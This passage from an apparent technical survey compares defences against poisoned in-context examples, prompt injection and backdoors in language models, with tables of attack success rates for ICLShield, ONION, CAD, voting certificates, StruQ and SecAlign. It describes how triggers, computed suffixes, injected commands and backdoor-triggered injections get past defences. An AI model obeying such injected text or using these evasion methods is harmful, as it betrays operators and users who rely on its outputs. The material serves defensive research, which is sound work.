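Clean examples now worked far better at the end than at the front, where they did little and, on LLaMA3.1-8b-Instruct, slightly raised the attack's success rate. Placing them at the front also raised the success rate on that model from 1.5 to 10.1 per cent for an attack that used harmful examples without optimised tokens.

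The content of the clean examples may explain the reversal. If they all show refusals, as they presumably do, putting them last should make refusal more likely, because *Calibrate Before Use* found that models favour answers near the end of the prompt. Clean film reviews have both labels, so putting them last doesn't consistently favour either one. The success rates fit this guess. With clean examples last, Vicuna and Mistral refused more often than they did with no examples, so the clean examples did more than cancel the attack. They may have taught the models to refuse in general, which a test on harmful requests alone can't detect.

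An instruction to be helpful, honest and safe was not an effective alternative to trustworthy examples. With the instruction, GGI's success rate on Vicuna was 97.8 per cent, slightly higher than without it.

An operator therefore can't assume that the best position for one task will suit another. Putting clean examples on both sides of the suspect ones is an obvious compromise, but these tests didn't include it.

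### ICLShield and its choice of examples

Ren and colleagues designed ICLShield for triggers in the context. Their flawed bound on a backdoor's success led them to look for clean examples that strongly favour the real task over the attacker's rule. The method needs a trusted set of labelled candidates and works as follows:

1. Convert each candidate and the suspect context into vectors, using the model's own representations, and compute their cosine similarity.
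2. Give the model the suspect context and each candidate's text, and record the probability of the candidate's true label.
3. Choose half of the new examples by highest similarity and the other half by highest probability.
4. Add them to the suspect context and classify queries as usual.

The similarity step is meant to find examples that resemble the trigger, because the attacker's rule should predict the wrong label for those. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so the method compares candidates with the whole context. Most of that context is ordinary review text, so the comparison only roughly measures similarity to the trigger. The second step gives higher scores to examples that the model already classifies confidently. Neither score depends on the query, so an operator needs to compute them only once per context.

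Across the main tests, ICLShield lowered the ASR by an average of 29 points. The word filter ONION and back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back, each lowered it by about 3. The 29-point average includes writing and reasoning tasks on which some attacks rarely worked even without a defence. For classification by the four GPT-type open models, ICLShield lowered the ASR by an average of 46 points on SST-2 and 49 on AG's News.

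The next table shows individual results against ICLAttack, in per cent. The ASR covers triggered texts whose true label isn't the target.

| Model and dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR, ICLShield | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, ICLShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, SST-2 | 99.8 | 30.4 | 91.3 | 86.3 |
| OPT-66B, SST-2 | 100 | 76.4 | 87.6 | 68.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B, SST-2 | 93.3 | 33.1 | 92.6 | 93.4 |
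| LLaMA3-8B, SST-2 | 47.6 | 17.2 | 94.7 | 94.4 |
| GPT-NEO-2.7B, AG's News | 97.0 | 9.3 | 69.3 | 53.8 |
| GPT-NEOX-20B, AG's News | 20.4 | 9.3 | 69.1 | 51.9 |

The two LLaMA models lost almost no clean accuracy. OPT-66B lost 19 points and still gave the attacker's label in 76 per cent of cases. The four GPT-type models lost 5 to 17 points on AG's News.

On GPT-NEOX-20B, the defence prevented about 11 successful attacks per 100 articles containing the trigger but added about 17 errors per 100 articles without it. If all errors matter equally, the defence would do more good than harm only when over 60 per cent of articles contained the trigger.

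The low attack success rates on AG's News may also overstate the protection. The attacker's label was "world", so a classifier that stopped answering "world" would reduce the attack success rate to zero. It would also misclassify every world story, about a quarter of the test articles if the topics are equally common. Clean accuracy for each topic would show whether the added examples had this effect.

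ICLShield weakened BadChain, the attack on worked reasoning, much more on LLaMA2-7B than on LLaMA3-8B. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the share of responses containing the attacker's false step fell from 86 to 15 per cent for LLaMA2-7B and from 98 to 64 per cent for LLaMA3-8B. LLaMA3-8B still gave the attacker's final answer to 47 per cent of the problems, down from 69 per cent.

Users can't access the internal vectors and probabilities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o that the selection needs, so Ren and colleagues reused examples they had selected with open models. On SST-2, the ASR fell from 6.9 to 3.7 per cent for GPT-3.5 and from 7.2 to 3.9 per cent for GPT-4o. On AG's News, it fell from 5.6 to 0.3 per cent for GPT-3.5 and from 11.8 to 2.3 per cent for GPT-4o. Clean accuracy changed by at most about 2 points. Because the attack seldom worked on these models even without the defence, the results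 are only weak evidence of how well the defence would work against a stronger attack.

The figure of 0.3 per cent is suspiciously low. GPT-3.5 misclassified 10.9 per cent of ordinary AG's News articles with the defence in place. If those errors were spread evenly over the wrong topics, about 3.6 per cent of articles from other topics would get the label "world" without any attack. The added examples seem to have made GPT-3.5 less likely to give that label in general, as well as less responsive to the trigger.

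### Why an earlier test found so little protection

Zhao and colleagues had already tried clean examples against ICLAttack. They used defensive demonstrations, a method Mo and colleagues proposed in 2023 that adds examples of the task to the prompt. Across five OPT models, this reduced the average ASR only from 94.3 to 83.7 per cent for the trigger sentence and from 96.0 to 91.8 per cent for the template variant.

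Two of those models allow a direct comparison, because both papers give the same ASR for them without a defence. The figures are percentages for the trigger sentence on SST-2.

| Measure | OPT-6.7B | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, no defence | 99.8 | 93.2 |
| ASR, defensive demonstrations | 99.2 | 94.8 |
| ASR, ICLShield | 30.4 | 36.4 |
| Clean accuracy, defensive demonstrations | 93.1 | 88.9 |
| Clean accuracy, ICLShield | 86.3 | 84.5 |

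The choice of model can't explain these gaps of 69 and 58 points, but it does affect how well a defence works. Defensive demonstrations lowered the ASR on OPT-30B from 85.2 to 52.8 per cent but had almost no effect on OPT-6.7B.

Ren and colleagues' theory suggests that careful selection of examples explains the 69-point gap. They tested selection on one small model, GPT-NEO-1.3B, with SST-2 reviews. The attack success rate was 92.2 per cent without a defence, 43.9 with examples chosen by similarity alone, 38.5 by confidence alone, and 36.0 by both. They also report that random selection was 9.2 points less effective than the full method, which would put it at about 45 per cent. If so, random clean examples achieved most of the reduction, and selection can't explain the gap unless it matters far more on OPT-6.7B.

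A further test on GPT-NEO-1.3B, which varied the number of added examples, complicates this conclusion. ICLShield's advantage, apparently over random selection, was 18 per cent with four examples and 51 per cent with six, which is hard to reconcile with a difference of only 9.2 points. The gains slowed after six examples, the number Ren and colleagues recommend.

The number of examples could therefore explain much of the disagreement, but Zhao and colleagues don't state how many they added. The position of the added examples could also contribute, since ICLAttack's success depends heavily on where the trigger appears in each text. Adding six random examples to the same poisoned context on OPT-6.7B, once before it and once after it, could separate these explanations from the effect of how the examples are selected.

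### Backdoors in the weights

Mo and colleagues designed defensive demonstrations for a different problem. Ren and colleagues describe the method as a defence against backdoors from poisoned training data and argue that it doesn't suit poisoned contexts. Zhou and colleagues list it among approaches that have shown promise against backdoors.

Clean examples may not be enough to stop a backdoor. In tests by Kandpal and colleagues, some backdoors worked every time even though each prompt contained four clean examples. Adding the trigger to examples with various true labels did weaken the backdoors. Such examples contradict the attacker's rule, while clean examples without the trigger only fail to support it.

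### Table rows that show the attack

For attacks that change the query, Djilani and colleagues produce contradicting examples by running the attack on the context's own rows and keeping the true labels. Suppose a small change to a past borrower's recorded income makes the classifier predict "repaid" for a loan that defaulted. The defender stores the altered row with the label "defaulted", so the context now includes an example of a default that the classifier had mistaken for a repaid loan.

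Adversarial in-context learning divides the context into five parts. It attacks the rows of one part while the model uses the other four as context, then replaces the originals with the altered rows and moves on to the next part. It repeats this for up to 20 rounds, always starting from the original rows so that the changes can't build up. The model's weights stay the same.

The tests used TabPFNv2 and TabICL on credit records (LCLD), phishing addresses (URL) and intensive-care records (WIDS), with at most 10,000 context rows. The attack, CAA, first follows gradients, then switches to an evolutionary search for small changes that cause an error and keep the row valid. The attacker could change rows by a distance of up to 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the defender.

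The table shows the percentage of positive-class rows that the models still classified correctly under attack. "New weights" refers to adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the model on attacked rows and leaves the context unchanged.

| Dataset | TabPFNv2, no defence | New context | New weights | TabICL, no defence | New context | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 9.0 | 41.2 | 12.0 | 10.2 | 39.6 | 20.4 |
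| URL | 25.2 | 69.4 | 31.2 | 20.2 | 75.6 | 22.6 |
| WIDS | 30.8 | 51.5 | 31.1 | 30.5 | 54.7 | 32.2 |

Changing the context helped much more than this fine-tuning did, and it lowered accuracy on unmodified rows of both classes by at most about 2 points.

Adding more ordinary rows gave no comparable protection. When Djilani and colleagues increased the context from 1,000 to 10,000 clean rows, robustness usually changed little, but it fell sharply for TabPFNv2 on the credit data. The protection came from the kind of evidence in the rows, which suggests that adding more rows from the same table would do little to help an operator facing altered queries.

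The protection also depended on the attack that produced the new rows. When the defender used only the gradient stage of CAA, TabPFNv2 classified 94.7 per cent of positive URL rows correctly under that gradient attack. Under the full attack it classified 25.9 per cent correctly, barely more than with no defence. In that case the context method also performed worse than fine-tuning, contrary to the paper's statement that it performed better in every comparison.

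Specialised models did even better after their own adversarial training. Under attack, the best of them correctly classified 69.9 per cent of positive rows on LCLD, 91.8 per cent on URL and 66.6 per cent on WIDS. But they were less consistent than the tabular foundation models, and some failed badly. On LCLD, adversarial training left the neural network STG with only 16.7 per cent accuracy on unmodified positive rows.

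Keeping the context secret is not a reliable alternative. Attackers who knew only a tenth of TabPFNv2's WIDS context, and used it to build their altered rows, cut the model's accuracy on positive rows from 70.5 to 36.9 per cent. Attackers who knew the whole context cut it to 30.8 per cent. Secrecy helped more on LCLD, where accuracy was 46.0 per cent when attackers knew a tenth of the context and 9.2 per cent when they knew all of it.

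Djilani and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the context. They suggest that their method could also help against poisoning and backdoors, but leave testing this to future work. One obvious difficulty is that the method keeps every row's recorded label. If a clerk has entered a false repayment, the method will alter that row's features but keep the false label.

Alparslan's experiment is better evidence that a true row in the right place can offset a false one, because genuine duplicates protected their target rows against a single false copy. But a defender can add such a duplicate only if they already know the case's outcome, in which case they don't need a classifier for it.

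### Retrieved examples and injected instructions

DARD applies a similar idea to examples that a system retrieves for each query. Yu and colleagues developed it to address the weakness they had found in retrieval. According to Djilani and colleagues' summary, DARD adds adversarially altered samples to the pool without any training, and improves both accuracy and robustness. Retrieval should suit this approach, since an altered query may resemble an altered example more closely than an ordinary one. An attacker who can write to the pool could still add false examples beside the defender's.

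Liu, Jia and colleagues ran the closest test for instructions in the query. They found that giving GPT-4 extra examples of the operator's task did little against an injected command. This fits the idea of shared properties, but the comparison is loose because the experiments used different models and nobody selected the GPT-4 examples to resist an attack.

The results for tables suggest that this defence may work better if the operator includes reviews that contain commands or false editorial notes, each with the label that the rest of the review deserves. Unlike ordinary reviews, these examples would show the model how to treat hostile text. However, they might protect against little beyond the wording they contain, as happened with the context built from the gradient attack. A fair test would therefore use different commands in the examples than in the queries.

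Examples can also include reasons for their labels. Djilani and colleagues cite a study in which people wrote explanations for the examples and the model then produced its own. Robustness improved by more than 6 per cent across several sets of deliberately misleading language problems. Those problems contain no injected commands, so the gain may not extend to prompt injection.

### Why keep the suspect examples?

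Every version of this defence needs a source of examples that the attacker can't write to. An operator who has one could instead discard the suspect examples and use only trusted ones, and Zhou and colleagues' own figures suggest that this would usually work better. The next table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over positive and negative SST-2 reviews.

| Model | Four attacked examples | Clean examples before the attacked ones | Two clean examples alone |
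|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7b | 50.2 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Vicuna-7b | 57.2 | 81.2 | 86.3 |
| LLaMA-13b | 56.7 | 83.7 | 87.1 |
| LLaMA3.1-8b | 53.7 | 70.4 | 90.4 |

Two clean examples alone did better on all four models, by 20 points on the newest. Similarly, on OPT-6.7B, the trigger sentence in the query produced the attacker's label in 2.6 per cent of cases with an untampered context, compared with 30.4 per cent under ICLShield.

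Keeping the suspect examples makes sense when the operator can't remove them or would lose too much information by doing so. A customer of a service built on someone else's prompt may be able to add text but not delete any. A bank may have verified only a few hundred of its million loan records, and the unverified rows probably hold most of the information about unusual borrowers. But the verified rows would then be a tiny share of the context, and few of them would lie near the row that an attacker has copied.

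An operator may also add trusted examples as a routine precaution, without any sign of an attack. The loss in clean accuracy then affects every query, but the examples help only if someone attacks. This precaution would be hard to justify given the losses on AG's News, but not given the LLaMA results on SST-2.

The trusted source itself needs protection. Checking its labels isn't enough, because ICLAttack's poisoned reviews are correctly labelled. If some of them got into the candidate pool, ICLShield's similarity step would tend to choose them, since reviews with the same trigger are among the texts most similar to a poisoned context.

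## Screening the context and limiting each example's influence

An operator who has no trusted examples to add can still check the ones already in the prompt. Filters and detectors are meant to remove hostile material before the model reads it, but they work only if that material differs from the rest in a way they measure. Voting can be used even if some examples are hostile, because it prevents any single example from determining the label.

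### Deleting and rewording suspicious text

ONION, which Qi and colleagues designed against backdoors in text classifiers, deletes words that make a text improbable:

1. Compute the perplexity of the text with a language model.
2. Delete one word, compute the perplexity again and put the word back. Repeat this for every word.
3. Permanently delete each word whose removal lowered the perplexity by more than a set threshold.

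Suppose the review "The whole cast is superb lamp" has a perplexity of 90. Removing "lamp" lowers the perplexity to 40, while removing "superb" raises it to 105. If the threshold is a drop of 20, ONION deletes "lamp" and keeps "superb".

Back-translation translates a text into another language and back, which changes the wording without looking for a trigger. Paraphrasing does much the same within one language. SCPD, for example, rewrites texts in a fixed grammatical structure.

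GGI's suffixes are stray words, so ONION should have a good chance of catching them. Zhou and colleagues tested this with four attacked examples per prompt. The table gives the percentage accuracy on negative reviews and, in brackets, the share of the lost accuracy that ONION recovered.

| Model | SST-2, GGI | SST-2, GGI and ONION | Rotten Tomatoes, GGI | Rotten Tomatoes, GGI and ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
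| OPT-6.7b | 2.0 | 17.6 (17) | 0.0 | 34.1 (37) |
| Vicuna-7b | 19.0 | 67.4 (78) | 6.7 | 60.6 (73) |
| LLaMA-13b | 13.4 | 23.6 (14) | 2.4 | 5.4 (3) |
| LLaMA3.1-8b | 8.2 | 8.0 (0) | 33.8 | 27.0 (0) |

On Vicuna-7b, ONION did almost as well as clean examples placed first, but on LLaMA3.1-8b it recovered nothing. The attack searches for suffixes separately on each model, so the suffixes may have been conspicuous words on Vicuna-7b and ordinary ones on LLaMA3.1-8b. One suffix Zhou and colleagues use as an illustration is a common preposition, which a filter for improbable words could easily miss. Counting the suffixes ONION deleted would test this explanation, but they don't report that number. The further loss on Rotten Tomatoes suggests that ONION may also have deleted useful words from the reviews.

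ICLAttack's trigger is a fluent sentence. Deleting a word from a sentence like "the seats were comfortable" usually makes the text less probable, so ONION tends to leave it intact. Zhao and colleagues tested all three methods on SST-2. The figures are percentages averaged over five OPT models.

| Method | ASR, trigger sentence | Clean accuracy | ASR, template | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
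| None | 94.3 | 91.7 | 96.0 | 90.7 |
| ONION | 87.0 | 88.4 | 98.2 | 88.8 |
| Back-translation | 93.6 | 88.6 | 83.5 | 90.4 |
| Paraphrasing (SCPD) | 67.7 | 79.1 | 89.3 | 88.9 |

Even ONION's 7-point reduction comes from a single model, OPT-30B, where the ASR for the trigger sentence fell from 85 to 45 per cent. On the other four models, it changed by between −2 and +5 points. Paraphrasing reduced the trigger sentence's ASR the most overall, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 13 points, presumably because rewriting a review can make its sentiment less clear. On OPT-30B, paraphrasing slightly raised the ASR.

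Ren and colleagues report average reductions of about 3 points for ONION and back-translation, but the results differ widely between datasets. Across their four GPT-type models on AG's News, the mean ASR fell from 60 per cent to 40 with ONION and 34 with back-translation, and clean accuracy hardly changed. On SST-2, the mean ASR fell only from 74 per cent to 73 with ONION and 68 with back-translation. ONION raised the ASR on LLaMA3-8B from 48 to 60 per cent. A good result on one model and dataset is therefore poor evidence that either filter will work on another.

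Back-translation mostly preserves meaning, and Ren and colleagues suggest that the trigger's effect carries over to sentences with similar meanings. Another, simpler reason may be that the remark about the seats can get the same new wording everywhere if the operator translates the examples and the query in the same way. The remark then still appears only in negative examples and in the attacker's query, so the false rule fits as well as before.

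None of these methods checks labels, so they would leave swapped labels in place. ONION should also miss fluent commands and false editorial notes, and a faithful translation would preserve any command in the text.

### Detecting injected instructions

Prompt injection detectors look for sentences meant to direct the model. In context-aware detection (CAD), Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik adapt ONION's idea of deleting text and comparing the results, but they delete whole sentences and compare meaning. A separate model turns the user's request and the retrieved document into a vector, first with a given sentence and then without it. The difference between the two vectors represents what the sentence adds. A small neural network takes this difference and a vector for the sentence alone as input, and CAD deletes the sentence if the network scores it as malicious.

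The user's request matters because an instruction to send money belongs in an invoice the user wants to pay, but not in a restaurant review.

The tests used two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, in which an agent running on GPT-4o mini carries out tasks such as banking while reading documents that may contain injections. The static attack uses fixed wording, while the adaptive attack, AutoDojo, repeatedly rewrites the injection based on how the defended agent responds. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of injection cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The last column shows the share of tasks completed without an attack. All figures are percentages, with AgentDojo first and AgentDyn second.

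| Defence | ASR, static | ASR, adaptive | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6, 50.0 | 52.5, 35.1 | 65.8, 46.7 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 56.1, 48.4 | 49.7, 35.6 | 62.6, 36.7 |
| DataFilter | 12.8, 22.4 | 33.8, 31.8 | 64.2, 40.0 |
| PIGuard | 0.0, 4.2 | 26.7, 17.8 | 44.5, 20.0 |
| DRIFT | 2.5, 3.4 | 6.1, 9.9 | 49.1, 18.3 |
| CAD | 0.0, 3.5 | 8.0, 8.6 | 57.6, 36.7 |

PIGuard, another detector, stopped every static attack on AgentDojo but only about half of the adaptive ones. Broader studies of adaptive attacks have found the same pattern. CAD was more robust to adaptive attacks. DRIFT, which restricts what the agent may do, was about as secure as CAD but completed half as many AgentDyn tasks. The AgentDojo results may overstate how well CAD works, because its synthetic training data imitated three of that benchmark's task areas. AgentDyn is the fairer test because it includes unfamiliar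 tools and goals.

The adaptive figures are best read as minimum success rates. With no defence, AutoDojo succeeded less often than the fixed wording, so its search doesn't always find the strongest attack. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik also trained the detector on reworded injections, which could reduce the adaptive ASR on AgentDojo to zero with a modest drop in completed tasks.

None of these tests used a poisoned example without an injected instruction, and CAD's design gives little reason to expect it to work on such examples. A swapped label adds no hostile sentence for CAD to delete, and a comment about the cinema's seats looks normal in a film review. CAD also can't remove an instruction embedded in a useful sentence without deleting the whole sentence.

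An operator who classifies security logs should be careful about deleting anything from them, because an injected instruction may be the best evidence that an entry is malicious.

### Checking table rows before each prediction

Alparslan checks whether any context row matches the query row in every feature, because a false row in a table has no odd wording or injected command to detect. The check needs no model or threshold, and it found every false copy in the experiment, whether there was one or five. It also flagged an average of 2 per cent of ordinary test rows, because some tables contain genuine duplicates.

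At that rate, a bank with 10,000 loan applications and one attack would get about 200 false alarms and one real one. Alparslan therefore treats an alarm as a reason to examine the prediction. The bank could narrow the list by removing the duplicates, running the model again and examining only the cases where the prediction changes. It shouldn't adopt the second prediction automatically, because a genuine duplicate is strong evidence about the right label.

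The operator could also flag near matches, which the exact check misses, but a looser definition of a match would produce more false alarms. Alparslan notes that a row could be even harder to find if it were close to the target only in the model's internal representation. Building such a row with gradients would require knowledge of the model, which this attacker doesn't have.

The duplicate check is also specific to one attack, and wouldn't catch the trigger rows in the network-traffic experiment by Nassiri and colleagues unless the query matched one exactly. A search for extreme values should catch the version that set features ten standard deviations above their mean. No check of individual rows can expose an attacker who only chooses which genuine rows enter the context, since every row is real and correctly labelled. Their version of that attack did no measurable harm, but the choice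 of rows can clearly affect predictions, since VIP-COP, a method they cite, improves predictions by choosing the examples and features in the context.

Alparslan draws three requirements from the experiment:

- **Access control.** Permission to write to the source table amounts to permission to influence predictions. Staff who don't record cases should have read-only access, and the same care applies to the programs that select rows and pass them to the model.
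- **Traceability.** The operator should log the context behind each prediction, where it came from and the state of the program that assembled it. Otherwise an attacker can delete a false row afterwards and leave no evidence. The log may also deter people who know that investigators can find the row later.
- **Validation at prediction time.** The operator can't know which application an attacker will target, so the check has to run before every prediction. Monitoring overall accuracy is no substitute, because the false copies barely changed it.

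These are ordinary security measures, but operators may not think to apply them to a model's context. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be protected against attacks on both training data and input data. It defines training data as data used to fit a model's parameters. Context rows aren't used to fit parameters, although they supply evidence in the same way training data does. Alparslan leaves open how the law classifies context rows and argues that the context needs protection either way.

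Access control and logging apply to text classifiers too. Neither can stop a hostile review, because a review classifier has to accept text from reviewers, but a log would preserve the review for investigators.

### Voting over separate groups of examples

Suppose the film classifier has 15 examples. The operator divides them into five fixed groups of three and runs the model on the query once with each group. Each run's label counts as one vote, and the classifier returns the label with the most votes.

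Say four groups vote "negative" and one votes "positive". An attacker who replaces one example can change only the vote of the group that contains it.

| Replaced examples | Worst possible vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4–1 for "negative" | "negative" |
| One | 3–2 for "negative" | "negative" |
| Two in the same group | 3–2 for "negative" | "negative" |
| Two in different groups | 3–2 for "positive" | "positive" |

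Each changed vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the runner-up, so it narrows the gap by two. The result therefore survives any replacement of k examples if

$$\text{winner's votes} - \text{runner-up's votes} \;\ge\; 2k+1$$

A 4–1 vote has a gap of 3 and survives one replacement, while a unanimous vote has a gap of 5 and survives two. This guarantee, called a certificate, holds whether the attacker uses a false label, a trigger or a computed suffix, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. It shows that the label won't change, but the original label may be wrong.

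The groups must stay fixed. If the operator fills them in order and the attacker inserts an example at the front, every later example shifts by one position and all five groups may change.

The idea comes from work on training data. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes Deep Partition Aggregation, in which Levine and Feizi train separate classifiers on separate parts of a dataset and let them vote. Such methods assume that only a small fraction of the dataset is poisoned. GGI breaks that assumption by altering every example. If the examples were split into five groups, ICLAttack's four to six triggered examples could also end up in most or all of them.

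Voting also has drawbacks. It requires five model runs, and each run uses only a fifth of the examples. This could seriously reduce the accuracy of tabular foundation models, which depends heavily on the number of context rows. If an attacker adds false copies of a loan application, five groups would protect a unanimous vote from one or two copies. An attacker who can write three rows may still change the votes of three groups, and a third row is usually no harder to write than the first two.

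Capping each row's weight also limits its influence. The same survey describes classifiers that take a majority vote among the training examples nearest to the query. With 25 neighbours and equal votes, one false copy has 4 per cent of the vote, compared with an average of 31 per cent for successful copies in TabPFN's weighted vote.

### Why the vote doesn't protect the query

All five runs read the same query. If a reviewer adds a command to label the review "positive", and the command works in every run, the vote changes from 4–1 for "negative" to 5–0 for "positive". The certificate still holds, but it covers only changes to the examples, not to the query. The unanimous vote also meets the condition for surviving two replaced examples, which could make the wrong answer look unusually safe. A backdoor in the model's weights causes the same problem, because every run uses the same model.

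A command hidden in one of the examples, by contrast, reaches only one group. The effectiveness of this defence therefore depends more on where the hostile text enters than on whether it is a command, a false label or a trigger.

Some direct evidence comes from work on retrieval. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which divides retrieved passages into separate groups, gets an answer from each group and combines the answers. In tests, it reduced attack success rates from over 90 per cent to roughly 10 per cent, both for passages containing false information and for passages containing injected instructions.

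### Certificates for retrieval and few-shot classification

RobustRAG answers questions in free text, so it can't simply count votes, because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Everest" and "Mount Everest". One version extracts keywords from each group's answer, counts each keyword at most once per group and asks the model to write a final answer from the frequent ones, without showing it the passages again. Another version combines the groups' probabilities for each next word. Since every probability lies between zero and one, a group containing malicious passages has limited influence on the total. A classifier with fixed labels can count votes directly, so it needs neither method.

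The certificate covers an attacker who knows the model, the defence and the question, and who can write anything in a limited number of passages and choose their positions in the search results. Xiang and colleagues focus on one hostile passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71 per cent correctly without an attack, compared with 69 per cent for ordinary retrieval. Xiang and colleagues could prove that RobustRAG's answer would stay correct whatever the hostile passage contained for 38 per cent of the questions. Ordinary retrieval carried no such guarantee for any question.

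The proof doesn't cover the questions that make up the gap between 71 and 38 per cent, though attacks on those questions could still fail. Xiang and colleagues also point out that no method can reliably recover the answer from the passages unless the useful ones outnumber the hostile ones. This may be less of an obstacle for an in-context classifier, because almost any genuine labelled review helps to show the model its task, whereas many retrieved passages don't contain the answer.

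Few-shot image classification is closer to the film classifier, because the attacker poisons labelled examples. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) presents LeFCert, a certified method for models that connect images or graphs with language. With up to three poisoned examples, its certified accuracy was 96 per cent on CIFAR-FS (small images) and 84 per cent on CUB200-2011 (bird photographs). On the bird photographs, Deep Partition Aggregation reached 66 per cent and a nearest-neighbour vote reached 46. These figures are much higher than RobustRAG's, but they don't apply to a language model's prompt, where the examples interact in ways LeFCert doesn't have to handle.

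Some methods draw random samples instead of using fixed groups, and their guarantees are then matters of probability. *SMSR* (2026) applies this to the stored memory of an agent. Suppose a search returns m memory entries, of which t are hostile, and each run reads s of them at random. The chance that a run reads no hostile entry is

$$p_{\text{clean}} = \binom{m-t}{s} \Big/ \binom{m}{s}$$

If one of 20 entries is hostile, a random sample of five has a 75 per cent chance of omitting it. If each contaminated run gives the attacker's answer, the attacker has a 10.4 per cent chance of winning a majority of five runs and a 7.1 per cent chance of winning a majority of seven. *SMSR* gives the same values for five and seven runs with a pool of 20 entries.

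This guarantee is weaker than that of fixed groups, where one hostile example can never change more than one vote. If the system draws new samples for every request, an attacker who can repeat the request may eventually succeed. The bound also rises quickly as the pool shrinks. With one hostile entry in a pool of eight and samples of five, each run has a 62.5 per cent chance of including the hostile entry, and the bound for five runs is 72 per cent. *SMSR* measured an attack success rate of 37.8 per cent in 450 trials, apparently with a pool of far fewer than 20 entries.

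*PRA-RAG* (2026) also samples subsets of retrieved texts and combines the results. By default, it retrieves eight texts and poisons one of them (20 per cent, rounded down). Like RobustRAG's main tests, this represents an attacker who can place only one item among the search results. Neither set-up matches an attacker who writes many similar false examples so that the search returns several of them.

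Voting may still help when there are too many poisoned examples for a certificate to cover. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) compares one model trained on a whole dataset with 20 models that each train on a separate part and then vote. The attacker poisoned 10 per cent of the data to make the models insert a chosen name or topic into their answers. Every part would have contained poisoned samples if they were spread evenly, but voting still reduced the attack's success rate for one name from 35.7 to 1.5 per cent.

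Splitting the context into groups might not weaken a poisoned context in the same way. The template variant of ICLAttack usually needed only one reworded example, so one poisoned example in each group might be enough for the attacker to win the vote.

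## Training models to resist hostile context

Filters and voting leave the model unchanged. A developer who controls the weights can instead train the model to resist hostile text, either by teaching it to ignore instructions in its data or by training it on contexts an attacker has altered.

### Rewarding the operator's task

*May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes StruQ, short for "structured queries", which trains a model to distinguish the operator's instruction from the data. Special tokens separate the two, and a filter deletes those tokens from incoming text so that an attacker can't forge them. The developer fine-tunes the model on ordinary samples and on samples with an extra instruction hidden in the data. In both cases, the target answer follows only the operator's instruction.

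For the film classifier, a hostile sample could be a negative review that ends with an instruction to output the label "positive". Training lowers the loss for the target answer, "negative". *StruQ* (2024) applied the method to Llama-7B and Mistral-7B and counted an attack as successful if the model printed a word requested in the injected text.

*SecAlign* (2024) presents a method that also trains on the answer the attacker wants. Each sample has a preferred answer, y_w, which follows the operator's instruction, and a rejected answer, y_l, which follows the injected one. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* gives the loss as

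$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before this training, β is 0.1, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. This is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). The loss starts at ln 2, or 0.69, because the two models are identical. Suppose training raises the probability of "negative" from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers that of "positive" from 0.4 to 0.1. The bracket is then 1.10 + 1.39 = 2.48, and the loss falls to 0.58. StruQ's loss would depend only on the probability of "negative", which is now 0.6.

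The next table compares the two methods on the phishing task described earlier under the combined ordinary attack. The figures are attack success rates in per cent over the same 500 cases.

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 53 | 7 | 0 |
| Llama3-8B | 100 | 39 | 0 |

These models also contained a backdoor, and injections with its trigger still got through both defences.

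Computed attacks are harder to stop than handwritten ones. *May I have your Attention?* reports that StruQ reduces the success of known handwritten attacks to nearly zero, but GCG, the gradient-guided suffix search, still succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. *SecAlign* reports that computed attacks succeed against its defense less than a quarter as often as against StruQ. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found a much smaller advantage over StruQ. On one of its two benchmarks, GCG scored 0.72 against SecAlign on a scale from 0 to 1, so its score against StruQ could be at most 1.4 times as high.

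### The instruction hierarchy

StruQ and SecAlign distinguish only between instructions and data. The instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024, ranks every source of text. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. The developer's system message usually ranks above the user's message, which ranks above retrieved documents and tool output.

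Developers have created the conflicting instructions needed for this training in several ways. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), another language model rewrote half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt. The model being trained was rewarded for reasoning about which instruction took priority before doing the task. *IH-Challenge* (2026), which presents OpenAI's training set, includes a sample prompt that imitates system instructions, using invented priority numbers, to extract a secret PIN.

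Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*. They argue that the OpenAI and NVIDIA training sets contain conflicts over how to do a task, but none between instructions to do different tasks. They therefore generated 9,544 pairs of text-processing instructions that operate on each other. For example, the system message is an instruction to put the user's message in tags, while the user's message is an instruction to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The preferred answer is the user's message, including its request, inside tags, and the rejected answer is the system message with its case swapped. A short program computes both answers, so nobody has to judge them.

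Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B-it on these pairs with DPO. Their main measure is the ratio of performance when instructions conflict to performance on the same tasks without a conflict. Averaged over four benchmarks, this ratio rose by 34.3 points for Qwen and 19.4 for Gemma. The benchmarks covered unfamiliar tasks, including requests hidden in tool output. Average performance on tasks without conflicts rose 1.7 points for Qwen and fell 1.1 for Gemma.

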